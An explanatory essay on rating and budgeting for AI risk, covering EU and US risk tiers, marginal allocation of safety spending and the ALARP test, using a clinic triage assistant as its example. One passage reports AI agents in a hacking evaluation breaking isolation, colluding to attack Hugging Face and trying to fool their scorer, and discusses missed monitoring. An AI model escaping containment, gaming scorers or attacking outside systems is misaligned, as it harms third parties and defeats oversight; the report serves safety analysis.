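Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended text, gives two ways a system can enter the high-risk tier. The system may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Or it may have a use on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services. The list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", so the clinics' assistant probably belongs in this tier if patients with emergencies use it.

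A provider can argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must document its reasons, register the system and show the documents to regulators on request. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception.

To add a use to the list, the European Commission must find that it poses at least as much risk as uses already there. Besides the likelihood and severity of harm, the criteria include whether people can opt out, whether a human can override the system, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether the harm can be reversed. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits, so the tier partly reflects how much risk the EU will tolerate for a given purpose.

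Rating by use is predictable, because a company can look up a system's tier before building it. But it is less sensitive to what actually happens. If doctors began using the clinics' summariser for patient handovers, the clinics would have to re-rate it. Handover notes are not on the EU's list, however, so the summariser's EU tier might not change unless it counted as a medical device.

### The postponement

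The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to listed uses on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the amending law took effect and delayed them by 16 months, and the duties for regulated products by a year. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the duties, such as risk management and human oversight, remain in place for all eight areas.

The main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still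 in development.

The clinics' assistant may therefore be high-risk today without any of the Act's high-risk duties applying to it. The delay is understandable, because without the standards companies would have had to guess how to comply. But a tier protects people only through its requirements, and patients face the same risk while those requirements are delayed.

The Act as adopted also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Article 9 requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable".

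### The US government's high-impact category

The US federal government has a simpler scheme for AI that its own agencies use. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which has a single special category, "high-impact". The Biden-era memorandum it replaced had separate categories for effects on rights and on safety. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB also listed uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing and treating patients.

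For high-impact AI, an agency must follow a set of minimum practices:

- test the system before using it, and write an assessment of its likely impact
- monitor its performance and train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight, and a way for people to appeal against decisions
- seek feedback from users and the public

OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to apply the minimum practices to high-impact systems, and told them to stop using any that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The minimum practices do not apply to AI that is not high-impact. The memorandum would cover a triage assistant in a veterans' hospital but not one in a private clinic. OMB can replace the memorandum without a vote in Congress, as it did with the previous one, so agencies need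 to check that it is still current.

Both governments ask how much a system influences a decision, so organisations can easily lower a system's tier by putting a person between the system and the decision and saying that the person decides. Whether that is true depends on what the person does. If nurses accept 99.9% of the triage assistant's suggestions after a four-second glance, its output is the principal basis for the decision, even if the job description assigns the decision to the nurses. The clinics could test this by adding some deliberately wrong suggestions to the nurses' queue and counting how many they catch, with a second nurse standing by.

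### Why AI systems are hard to rate

Rating a model is difficult partly because it can have thousands of uses. The same language model might power both the clinics' triage assistant and their summariser, so a single rating would be wrong for at least one of them. Khlaaf recommends assessing each use separately and compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. This works well for a clinic with three systems, but less well for the model's developer, who cannot foresee every use and may never hear about most of them.

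Laboratory results may also fail to hold in practice. Suppose the vendor measured the triage assistant's error rate of 1 in 2,000 on clearly written messages. In the clinics, a tenth of patients write in a second language, and for them the rate is 1 in 200. The clinics would then see about 95 errors a year instead of 50, and more than half would affect these patients. An overall error rate would not show this, which is a good reason to record the people affected separately for each hazard.

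A rating can also become outdated. NIST warns that some risks are latent at first and may grow as a system evolves. The vendor may replace the underlying model overnight, or connect the assistant to the appointment system so that it can cancel bookings as well as suggest them. With only a yearly review, such changes could go unnoticed for months. The clinics could instead require a new rating whenever the model, its tools or its use changes, and the contract could require the vendor to notify them.

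### When a test is riskier than a product

Tier schemes mostly concern systems already in use. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This is usually sensible, because if clinics test a triage assistant on last year's records, its mistakes can't cause a patient to be wrongly sent home.

The assumption fails when the system can act outside the test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the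 automated scorer.

This test was more dangerous than a product in several respects. OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks, in some cases with far more time to reason than its customers' agents get. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. The evaluation also lacked many of the safeguards on OpenAI's products, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In later experiments, restoring ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A rating for the product would therefore have been a very poor guide to the risk of the test.

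A team can remove the safeguards that would distort a test and strengthen the rest. A filter that blocks hacking would ruin a measurement of how well a model can hack, so there was a reason to remove some safeguards. But a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a human need not distort the measurement, and OpenAI had not run its monitors on these evaluations either. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate in hindsight.

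OpenAI does not appear to have published any risk rating it gave the run beforehand. Its technical report calls the run "routine testing", which suggests nobody treated it as exceptional, although a routine test can still have a high rating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, during an earlier run. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. METR's investigators concentrated on the agents' behaviour, so their findings do not show how OpenAI had assessed the risk.

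Besides the problem on its own computers, OpenAI has disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners, in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards.

A test can need a higher tier than a product, but not every test belongs in the top tier. Checking whether a model can spell does not need an isolated network, and if safe tests become slow and expensive, developers will run fewer of them and learn less about their models. OpenAI now sets the requirement by ability, monitoring the reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation where they can use tools. Developers' capability thresholds similarly trigger stronger safeguards for a model.

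This rule is hard to apply to a new model's first test, because the developer has to choose a tier before the test has shown how capable the model is. The cautious solution is to assume that the new model is at least as capable as the strongest earlier one, start in the tier above the earlier model's, and relax the requirements only when the results justify it.

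## Dividing a limited safety budget

Once every system meets the requirements of its tier, a team usually has some money left and has to decide where to spend it. Dividing it in proportion to each system's risk ignores how much the spending would reduce that risk.

A limited safety budget should go where the marginal risk reduction, the expected harm that the next unit of spending removes, is greatest. For example, when the clinics' triage assistant refers the 5% of cases where its confidence is lowest, nurses spend about 12 hours for each error prevented. Extending referrals to half of all cases would take 900 hours for each further error prevented. The assistant may still be the clinics' riskiest system at that point, but the nurses could probably prevent more harm elsewhere.

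### The equal-marginal rule

Suppose the last $10,000 the clinics spent on the triage assistant removed $30,000 of expected harm, while the last $10,000 they spent on the chatbot removed $12,000. Moving $10,000 from the chatbot to the assistant would add $12,000 of expected harm from the chatbot and remove a little under $30,000 from the assistant. The clinics could keep moving money until the last $10,000 spent on each system removed the same amount of harm. After that, no transfer would reduce the total expected harm.

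With a fixed budget, then, expected harm is lowest when the last unit spent on each system removes the same harm. A system whose first unit would remove less than that gets nothing. In symbols, let *x*ᵢ be the spending on system *i*, and *r*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) the marginal risk reduction at that level of spending. The best division satisfies

*r*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) = λ if *x*ᵢ > 0, and *r*ᵢ(0) ≤ λ if *x*ᵢ = 0,

where λ is the same for every system and the *x*ᵢ add up to the budget. A larger budget means a lower λ, so more systems qualify for money.

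The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit spent on a system removes less harm than the one before. Some safeguards, however, remove no harm until they are complete. Half of an isolated test network protects nobody, so a team that looked only one unit of spending ahead would never build one. The team should treat the whole network as one purchase and compare the harm it would remove with what the same money would remove elsewhere.

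### Three systems and nine units

Suppose an organisation has three systems, with expected yearly harm of $10 million, $1 million and $0.1 million. Each unit of safety spending on a system halves its remaining harm, and the organisation can afford nine units.

| How the organisation divides the money | Units on each system | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3, 3, 3 | $1.39 million |
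| Everything on the riskiest system | 9, 0, 0 | $1.12 million |
| In proportion to risk | 8.11, 0.81, 0.08 | $0.70 million |
| Equal-marginal rule | 6.16, 2.84, 0 | $0.38 million |

A team can get very close to the best answer by buying one unit at a time, each time for the system where it removes the most risk. The first four units go to the riskiest system, where they remove $5 million, $2.5 million, $1.25 million and $625,000. A fifth unit there would remove about $312,000, but a first unit on the second system removes $500,000, so the team buys that instead. The remaining four units alternate between the two systems. The third system gets nothing because its first unit would remove only $50,000, less than the $125,000 that the ninth unit removes.

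The proportional split does worse because it spends about eight units on the riskiest system. The eighth unit removes only about $39,000 of harm, while more than half of the second system's harm remains.

No finite amount of spending reduces the harm to zero. Even with the best division, the organisation would need about 35 units to get the total below $1,000 and about 65 to get it below $1. Aiming for zero failures in the riskiest system would therefore use all nine units and leave the other two systems unprotected, as in the table's second row.

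The best split also depends on what spending achieves, which can matter more than the size of the risk. Suppose the riskiest system is so hard to improve that each unit removes only 0.1% of its harm. The first unit spent there would remove $10,000 of harm, and all nine units would do more good on the other two systems, so the system with 90% of the risk would get nothing. Spending nothing on it doesn't make it acceptable, and if nobody can reduce its risk at a reasonable price, the organisation should consider switching it off or paying for research into better safeguards.

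### How real spending compares

In the 1990s, Tammy Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis studied how far American spending on health and safety departed from this rule. They compared 185 measures for preventing early deaths, and Tengs later summarised the results for NCPA, a US think tank. The measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. If the same money had gone to the most cost-effective measures, it could have saved about 1.23 million years of life and prevented about 60,000 more deaths a year.

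Each year of life saved cost $236 through screening black newborns for sickle-cell disease and $5.4 million through controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants. The plants had fully adopted the controls, while a fifth of black newborns went unscreened. Moving $45,000 a year from the controls to the screening would have gained 192 years of life. Among 587 measures, Tengs et al. (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, found a median cost per year of life saved of $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for toxin control.

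Some of the money was wasted, even though the 185 measures' average cost of about $36,000 per year of life saved looks like good value. The same $21.4 billion would have saved the most years of life if the country had funded every measure that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life and none that cost more. This single cut-off plays the same role as λ in the formula.

Tengs also tested simpler ways of setting priorities, using ten of the measures and a budget of $210 million. Ranking the measures by cost-effectiveness would have saved 9,325 years of life, compared with 8,999 if those affecting the most people were funded first and 8,357 if those with the largest total effect were. The actual spending saved 7,645, so even a crude ranking can save many more years of life than no ranking.

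These figures count only years of life, so they undervalue measures that mainly prevent injuries or pollution. Also, nobody controlled the whole $21.4 billion. The money for emission controls at a phosphorus plant, for example, was never available for screening babies. The 60,000 deaths were therefore a loss to society that no single official could have prevented. A company can move money between its own AI systems more easily, but it usually knows much less about what each safeguard achieves.

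### The Gordon-Loeb model

The equal-marginal rule assumes a fixed budget. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) examines how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The expected loss is the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds times the money the firm would lose. Spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, with diminishing returns. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

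In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, the expected loss is $400,000. Spending $100,000 halves it, saving $200,000. Spending another $200,000 would halve it again but save only $100,000 more. The best amount is exactly $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. For two broad families of curves relating spending to protection, they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%.

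The halving rule from the three-system example has the same ceiling, and it makes the reason easier to see. Suppose each halving costs $100,000.

- If the expected loss is $100,000, the first halving would save only $50,000, so the firm should spend nothing.
- If the expected loss is $10 million, the firm should spend about $610,000. That removes nearly all of the loss but is only 6% of it.
- The share peaks in between, at about 37%, when the expected loss is about $392,000.

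Protection is either too expensive to buy much of, or so cheap that a small share of the loss buys plenty.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend. Under one of their two families of functions, a firm facing a potential loss of $400,000 should spend nothing when an attack has less than about a 10% chance of success, because the information is already fairly safe, or more than about a 70% chance, because protection has become too expensive.

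The 37% limit assumes that the firm faces a single threat, whose likelihood does not respond to the firm's defences. It also assumes that the firm already has basic security, so new protection has no fixed cost, and that the firm considers only the average outcome, which is why Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses. Their result therefore sets no limit on spending to prevent an AI catastrophe.

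Even with those assumptions, the limit isn't universal. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but for which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one condition on the curve's smoothness let the figure come arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if a safeguard costs $99, removes a $100 loss completely, and does proportionally less when the firm buys only part of it, the firm should buy all of it.

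Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou have since applied the model to attacks that use AI. According to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), they still advise that firms should generally spend no more than 37% of the expected loss. They also warn that firms struggle to estimate the chance of a breach and the effect of their spending, and that breaches harm customers and partners as well as the firm.

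Suppose the triage assistant's errors cost patients $2 million a year but the clinics only $200,000 in claims. Under a 37% ceiling, the clinics could spend up to $74,000 if they counted only their own losses, and up to $740,000 if they counted the patients' losses instead. A company that uses the model should first decide whose losses to count.

### When nobody knows what a safeguard achieves

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of how much harm the next unit of spending would remove, and organisations rarely have a good one. A bad estimate can make the equal-marginal rule worse than a cruder method. Suppose the organisation with nine units believes that each unit halves the harm in every system, but a unit really removes only 30% of the harm in the riskiest one. Its equal-marginal plan would leave $1.35 million of harm, while the simpler proportional split would leave $1.22 million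 and the best possible division would leave $1.14 million.

The organisation doesn't have to commit all nine units at once, though. After spending four, it would expect the riskiest system to cause about $625,000 of harm a year. If the measured figure is $2.4 million, it can correct its estimate and move the remaining money. A team only needs to estimate where the next unit should go, which is easier than estimating the whole curve.

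This works for failures that happen often enough to measure. When a failure is expected once in fifty years, the team won't learn from experience whether a safeguard has halved its likelihood. It has to rely on judgement and on tests of the safeguard. Spreading the money more evenly is a sensible way to limit the harm if that judgement is wrong or the tests mislead.

### Attackers who adapt

In the three-system example, spending on one system doesn't affect the harm from another. That is a fair assumption for a triage assistant's accidental errors but a poor one for attacks, because attackers can change their plans in response to a defence (Zhuang and Bier, 2007).

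Suppose thieves can steal patients' data through either the chatbot or the triage assistant. A theft through the chatbot does $1 million of harm and one through the assistant does $5 million, but the thieves can sell the data for the same price either way, so they attack whichever system is easier to break into. At first, 40% of attacks on the chatbot would succeed, compared with 20% on the assistant. The thieves therefore attack the chatbot, doing an average of $400,000 of harm per attack. The clinics then pay to improve the chatbot until only 10% of attacks on it would succeed. This leads the thieves to switch to the assistant, which raises the average harm per attack to $1 million.

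*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) analyses this problem with a model in which a defender divides money among targets, and an attacker sees the division and picks one target. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each target. A version of the equal-marginal rule still applies to the targets worth defending, but the defender has to count the attacks that each investment diverts to other targets. The defender can make any target too secure relative to the rest. The best choice can also be to leave a low-value target undefended, even if an attack on it would certainly succeed.

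When each target has its own owner, the owners tend to spend too much in total, because each gains from pushing attackers towards somebody else. A company whose product teams all buy their own security could have the same problem, so a central team should at least review how the budget is divided. But Bier notes that some defences, such as removing a virus from one computer, also protect other targets. Separate owners spend too little on these.

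When there are very many similar targets, protecting each one separately is impractical, and Bier suggests making attacks harder to carry out instead. AI developers have this problem with jailbreaks, because they can't block every possible prompt one by one. Even against the most resistant model in Gray Swan's contest, a persistent attacker would probably succeed, but one limited to ten tries would have only about a 3% chance. Suspending accounts after a few suspicious prompts could therefore help more than further work on blocking any particular prompt, at least until attackers find an easy way to open new accounts.

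Defenders can also make their checks unpredictable. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing human and AI reviewers among areas such as coding and medicine, with methods that US air marshals and the Coast Guard have used to plan patrols. Coding errors may be more common and medical errors more harmful, so an hour of review may prevent more harm in one area than in the other. Reviewers would choose what to check partly at random, with more checks where failures do more damage, so an attacker who knows the plan still can't tell which conversations they will read.

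Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary figures are hard to estimate and that reviewers should focus on rare, severe failures instead of the average error. They report no trial of their proposal on an AI system. Bier's model is also simplified, since its attacker sees every defence perfectly and strikes only once. Criminals who can attack every system at once have less reason to switch between them.

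### Shared safeguards and small harms

A safeguard may serve several systems, so comparing systems one at a time can overlook it. Suppose a log of everything the clinics' AI systems do would cost $30,000 a year and prevent $15,000 of harm from the triage assistant, $12,000 from the chatbot and $10,000 from the summariser. Nobody responsible for just one of these systems would buy it, although it would prevent $37,000 of harm in total.

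Safeguards can also overlap. Suppose a nurse and a second AI model would each catch 40 of the triage assistant's 50 errors. Either may be worth paying for on its own, but if they catch the same 40, the clinics gain nothing by adding the second. Two safeguards may also fail together because they share a fault, which is called a common-cause failure.

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argued that funding measures in order of priority until the money runs out generally gives poor results when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. Cox recommends choosing the best combination of measures, as an investor chooses a portfolio. A team can still use the equal-marginal rule if it recalculates the benefit of every remaining safeguard after each purchase. For a short list, it can compare all the combinations. Twenty safeguards have about a million combinations, which a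 computer can check quickly if someone has estimated how the safeguards interact.

Small harms can also add up to a large one. The third system in the example gets no money and goes on causing $100,000 of harm a year. A thousand systems like it would cause $100 million of harm a year, but under the rule, none of them would get any money. If one unit could buy a shared safeguard that removed 1% of the harm from all thousand, it would prevent $1 million of harm a year, and the organisation should buy it fourth. The team therefore has to list safeguards as well as systems, and look for failures that many systems have in common.

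Another approach is to set limits on risk. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a system of the same name for monitoring AI risk. It uses a "risk budget", with a maximum risk for each of an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, and is meant to track continually how much of the total each component uses. The total alone doesn't show whether every component is within its limit, because unused room in one can offset an excess in another.

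A limit on expected harm can show that the budget is too small, which the equal-marginal rule cannot do. If the organisation with three systems set a limit of $300,000, it would need about ten units, and nine would not be enough however it divided them. The limit does not show how to divide those ten units most effectively, so it works well alongside the equal-marginal rule.

### Detection and recovery

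Prevention makes failures rarer, while detection and recovery make them less harmful. *A Risk-First Approach to Setting an Information Security Budget*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, gives the example of a firm that buys a firewall to keep attackers out and keeps backups in case the firewall fails.

Once the most efficient prevention is in place, recovery is often a better use of the remaining budget. Even with the first 5% of cases referred, the triage assistant still sends ten patients a year home by mistake. If, instead of taking more referrals, nurses chose 6,000 of the patients sent home by age and symptoms and phoned them a few hours later, the calls would take 500 hours at five minutes each. If they caught four of the ten errors in time, that would be 125 hours per error, compared with 900 for further prevention.

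Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied how to divide a budget against an attacker who adapts. In their model, an attacker and a defender race to find a flaw in an AI system. The defender can spend on testing, to find the flaw first, or on incident response, to end a break-in sooner. The attacker gives up if the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher when a break-in is worth more to the attacker and lower when searching for flaws costs more.

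Suppose the defender takes a week on average to find a flaw and a week to end a break-in, and the threshold is 4. In the model, the attacker then has a 50% chance of success, and the expected time compromised is 3.5 days per flaw. Doubling the speed of either discovery or repair cuts the chance of success to 29%. But faster repair also halves the length of each break-in, so it reduces the expected time compromised to about one day, compared with about two days for faster discovery. Doubling both speeds makes the attack not worth attempting.

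The best spending follows the equal-marginal rule, after accounting for the attacker's response. The defender may fund testing, incident response, both or neither, and accepting some attacks is sometimes better than paying for complete deterrence. These conclusions depend on measuring harm by how long a break-in lasts. Fast recovery would be worth much less against a thief who copies every patient's record in the first minute, because the damage is done before any repair can start.

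*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender who splits a fixed budget between detection and prevention. In this model, detection can deflect attacks in ways that worsen extreme losses across the financial system. Once attackers are capable enough, the defender should spend nothing on detection and everything on prevention and on reducing the exposures that institutions share. This result depends on how strongly detection deflects attackers, so a bank would need evidence that its own monitoring worsens extreme losses before cutting it.

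### Who benefits and who pays

The equal-marginal rule adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. If it costs more to protect the clinics' patients who write in a second language, the rule may direct money to everyone else, even though these patients already face more errors. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), guidance for British officials, recommends directing limited resources by cost-effectiveness but also requires the effects on different groups to be acceptable. The clinics could guarantee every group a minimum level of protection and apply the rule to the remaining money.

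The people who give something up to enlarge a safety budget may not be the ones it protects. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) applies marginal reasoning to the choice of what to give up at a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In Gan's scenario, the developer initially uses 50% of its computing power for research on stronger models, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety research. Extra safety research has to take computing power from one of the other two uses. Gan compares these two options by how much each reduces catastrophic risk per unit of service that customers lose.

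Taking computing power from research on stronger models also delays the day when that research ends and customers can use the chips. Because of this delay, it is better to take the computing power from customers now if they could use more than about 63.5% of the chips after the research ends, and from research otherwise. The better source also depends on how computing power is divided at the start. One developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, research is the better source whatever share customers could use later.

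Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI if the developer proceeds at full speed. Taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers this chance to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months of development. The same policy lowers a 25% starting chance to 14%. These percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. But the 63.5% threshold is the same in both cases, so people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe could still agree on which source requires the smaller sacrifice.

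## Deciding when enough has been spent

A safety budget can be divided well and still be too small. British law has a test for whether an organisation has spent enough, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The organisation must keep reducing a risk until the next safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, died when the side of an unsupported part of an underground road fell on him. The law required mine owners to secure such roads unless this was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that supporting this road would mean supporting every road in every mine, which would cost too much. In 1949 the Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the Board only had to support the roads that needed it, and had never assessed which ones did. Lord Justice Asquith said that, before any accident, an owner must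 weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave the risk alone only if it is so small in comparison that there is "a gross disproportion between them".

The clinics would repeat the Board's mistake if they refused to have nurses review chest-pain cases because reviewing all cases would be too expensive. They also couldn't refuse on the grounds that they lacked the money. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ignores whether a company can afford a safeguard when judging whether it has done enough. This partly answers the complaint that ranking risks takes the budget as given, because ALARP requires a budget large enough to meet its test.

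### The three bands

How much an organisation must spend also depends on how much danger people are in. The usual scheme comes from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The scheme has three bands, based on a person's yearly risk of death from the activity.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the organisation must do |
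|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the upper limit and 1 in a million | Add safeguards until the next one would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep existing precautions working |

HSE chose the limits by looking at risks people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 was the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, although fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, faced more. The limit for the public is ten times lower and happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which few people worry about. These comparisons show what risks people tolerated at the time, which is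 weaker evidence about what they should tolerate.

This scheme distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk to get some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is.

The bands are also less rigid than they look in the table. ONR explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that most of the limits are policy, which tells its inspectors where to concentrate. The duty to do what is reasonably practicable is law and applies in every band, so even a company with a risk of one in ten million must make an improvement that costs almost nothing.

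### How much is grossly too much

The courts have never said exactly what counts as gross disproportion, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors worked from figures that HSE gave the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a safeguard could cost up to three times its benefit before it became unreasonable. For risks to the public, the limit was twice the benefit when the risk was low and ten times when it was high.

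Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. A new safeguard would halve that chance for 20 years.

1. The safeguard removes a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths, which is 0.0025 expected deaths a year.
2. Over 20 years it prevents 0.05 expected deaths.
3. At an assumed £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £100,000.
4. With a factor of 10, the company must buy the safeguard if it costs up to about £1 million.

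The factor of 10 is appropriate if the same 50 people live beside the works and the accident would kill them all, because each then faces a risk at the public limit. With a factor of 2, the company could refuse any safeguard that cost more than £200,000. The choice of factor therefore matters more than most refinements to the calculation. For example, discounting the benefits at 1.5% a year, the highest rate HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows for health and safety, lowers the £1 million only to about £860,000.

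The value of a life is an assumption too. HSE's checklist used about £1.34 million in 2003 prices, and doubled it for deaths from cancer. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered major accidents at chemical sites and used about £1.65 million in 2008.

The calculated value of preventing a rare accident can be small even when many people would die. The checklist gives the example of a chemical explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Eliminating that risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth only £9,283, so even a rule that the company spend up to 10 times the benefit would justify no more than about £93,000. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, that limit would be £9.3 million. A company that underestimates the chance of a disaster can therefore justify spending almost nothing to prevent it.

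HSE has several rules to limit this. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, cost is not a convincing reason to refuse a safeguard priced at less than three times the ceiling. The chemical works, for instance, could not use its £1 million ceiling to reject a £2 million safeguard. A company must also subtract any savings the safeguard brings, and may not inflate the cost by pricing a deluxe version.

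A company cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid established good practice, and the calculation alone never proves that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Most decisions start from what competent organisations already do, and companies add a calculation only where good practice gives no clear answer. AI has much less settled practice, so an AI developer would have to rely on the calculation more than a chemical company does, and with worse estimates.

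Some lawyers think requiring gross disproportion is a mistake. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* summarises the ruling as requiring disproportion, but not gross disproportion. Regulators have kept the stricter test, though the government plans to define gross disproportion in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

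The multiplier can also reduce the total number of lives saved. At £2 million a life, a factor of 10 means spending up to £20 million for each death prevented, and a factor of 2 means spending up to £4 million. With a fixed budget, moving £1 million from the first kind of safeguard to the second could prevent 0.25 deaths instead of 0.05. The equal-marginal rule would require that move. Applying ALARP means saving fewer lives in total to protect the people in the most danger. That is defensible, but an organisation that applies both rules should know that they can conflict.

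### Applying the test to the clinics

Ten errors a year remain after nurses review the triage assistant's least certain 5% of cases. Phoning selected patients would take 500 hours of nurses' time and catch four of them, and referring half of all cases would take another 4,500 hours and catch five.

If a nurse costs £30 an hour, one error in 50 causes a serious injury, and preventing such an injury is worth £200,000 (close to HSE's 2003 value for a permanently incapacitating injury), then the phone calls cost £15,000 and bring a benefit of £16,000. The clinics should make them even without a multiplier. On the same assumptions, the extra referrals cost £135,000, nearly seven times their benefit of £20,000. The clinics could refuse to make these referrals if the multiplier were 2, but not if it were 10.

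Once the calls are in place, only six errors remain. If the referrals would catch half of those, their benefit falls to £12,000 and the ratio of their cost to their benefit rises to about eleven, so they are no longer required even under a factor of 10. A company could exploit this by buying a cheap safeguard first to make a better one look too expensive. ONR limits this by expecting companies to choose the safest option that is reasonably practicable.

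The sum should also reflect how well nurses would do without the assistant, which NIST calls the human baseline. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) covers neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical work. Its measure of risk includes a model's benefits, so that a team can compare different ways of doing the same job.

### Error budgets

Software teams often use a simpler stopping rule called an error budget, which is the amount of failure a team allows itself over some period. A website with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for 0.1% of the time, which is about 43 minutes in 30 days. While some of the budget remains, the team can release new features and accept that a few will break something. Once the 43 minutes are gone, it stops releasing features and works on reliability. A team that never touches its budget may be spending too much on reliability.

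This works for outages because one minute offline is usually much like another. AI errors vary far more in severity. If the clinics gave the triage assistant a 99.9% target, it would be allowed 100 errors in its 100,000 yearly cases. Suppose it made 95 trivial errors and 5 dangerous ones last year, and 50 trivial and 40 dangerous ones this year. Its total has fallen from 100 to 90, which is under budget, but it is endangering eight times as many patients.

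The clinics therefore need a separate budget for each level of severity, perhaps like this:

| Failure | Yearly budget | When the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or confusing reply | 2,000 | The vendor fixes it before adding features |
| Healthy patient sent to hospital | 300 | The clinics retest the assistant's thresholds |
| Urgent patient sent home | 10 | Nurses review every "not urgent" suggestion |
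| Assistant closes a case on its own | 0 | The clinics switch it off |

Only the last row can be zero, because that is the only failure here that the clinics can rule out by design.

One alternative is a single budget in which each dangerous error counts as, say, a thousand trivial ones. But a large enough reduction in spelling errors could still offset another missed heart attack. Separate budgets prevent this tradeoff.

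Error budgets work poorly for very rare failures. If the clinics allow one death every ten years, an assistant that causes deaths at twice that rate still has an 82% chance of causing none in a given year. The budget would run out too late to be useful. The clinics would have to budget for near misses instead, such as urgent cases that a nurse caught at the last moment. They would also have to look for errors, which are less obvious than a website outage because a wrongly reassured patient may never come back to complain.

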